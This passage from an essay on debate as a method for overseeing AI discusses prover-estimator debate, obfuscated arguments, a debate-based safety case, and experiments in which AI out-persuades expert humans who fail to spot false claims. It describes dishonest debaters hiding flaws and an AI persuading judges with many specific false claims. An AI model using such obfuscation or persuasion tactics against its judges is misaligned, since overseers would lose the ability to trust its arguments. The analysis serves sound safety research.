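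*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* addresses a weakness in the original theory, which expected honest debaters to carry out an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the method also avoids obfuscation, because the debaters no longer break claims down and must write out the whole argument in a form that humans can judge. For the piece of code, they would have to document how and why every part works and prepare an answer to every plausible criticism. This gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

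Prover-estimator debate, the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, keeps the smaller claims but changes what the opponent has to do:

1. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator, Bob, gives each of these a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two then debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach something a human can judge.

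Bob can now win without finding the flaw, as long as he gives probabilities that Alice can't reliably show to be wrong. If she has scrambled the programs so well that she can't find the computer at fault either, she won't know which probability to challenge, and Bob wins on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can win against any dishonest Bob, and that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing effort comparable to hers. Alice's argument is suitable if its smaller claims can be settled and if it is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the main claim. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities.

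The claim about the 10,000 computers shows how demanding stability is. Suppose the computers' faults are independent and Bob thinks each computer is 99.99 per cent likely to be harmless. The chance that all of them are harmless is then

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

If he raises each probability to 99.999 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. The argument is unstable because changing the probability of each small claim by less than a hundredth of a percentage point greatly changes the probability of the big one. Alice would lose on average if she used this argument, even if every computer were harmless. She would need a more stable one, perhaps that the world's computers are too weak to run a mind.

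Rejecting delicate arguments helps screen out catastrophes as long as Alice has to argue that a plan is safe. The method then rejects any plan whose safety depends on a delicate argument, including some good plans. If she had to argue that the plan is terrible, a delicate but correct objection would fail and the plan would go ahead. The people who set up the debate therefore have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

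The main theorems also assume that, whichever answer to a question is right, there is a proof of it that people can check in limited time. For hellworlds, this means that every terrible world needs a checkable proof that it is terrible, and every other world needs a checkable proof that it isn't. The first requirement is close to what Demski assumes. Prover-estimator debate makes it harder to hide a false claim in a long argument, but it doesn't show that the required proofs exist.

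In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out what else debate would need before anyone could use it to argue that an AI is safe. In a summary of the paper, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Exploration matters because a debater can't learn to make an objection that it never tries during training. With all of these in place, debate would reward the right behaviour, and the team thinks continued training during use could then make the AI behave well enough in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster. That argument doesn't cover choosing the future of the world, where one mistake could be a disaster. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that honest debaters may still disclose information that people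 would rather they didn't.

Most experiments so far have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. Accuracy is easy to measure on these questions because their answers are known, but nobody has a set of correct answers about which futures violate human values.

### How easily can an AI persuade people?

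Demski's argument and the theorems about debate both need judges who are persuaded more reliably by true explanations than by false ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four persuasion experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. To provide a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

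| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind it.

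When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the human debaters, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached ones. Normally it answered almost instantly and averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

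People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and people were just as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from them. If a judge hears only from an AI that defends a siren world with forty false but specific claims, the judge may come away feeling well informed.

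The AI could change what people did as well as what they said. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring for elections in which people have time to think again, but less so for an irreversible decision about the future, because a single mistake by the judges would be permanent.

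These experiments had no second AI to answer the first, so they weren't debates. A rival could have checked all 37 claims as fast as the AI made them and told the listener which were false. It could also have added 37 more, leaving the listener to choose between two sets of claims that were impossible to check. Limiting the length of each turn seems sensible in either case. The original proposal for debate already had the two sides make short statements, and the experiment with the slower AI suggests that this would remove some of the advantage of volume. But a short limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle flaw, so it could protect the siren worlds whose faults take longest to describe.
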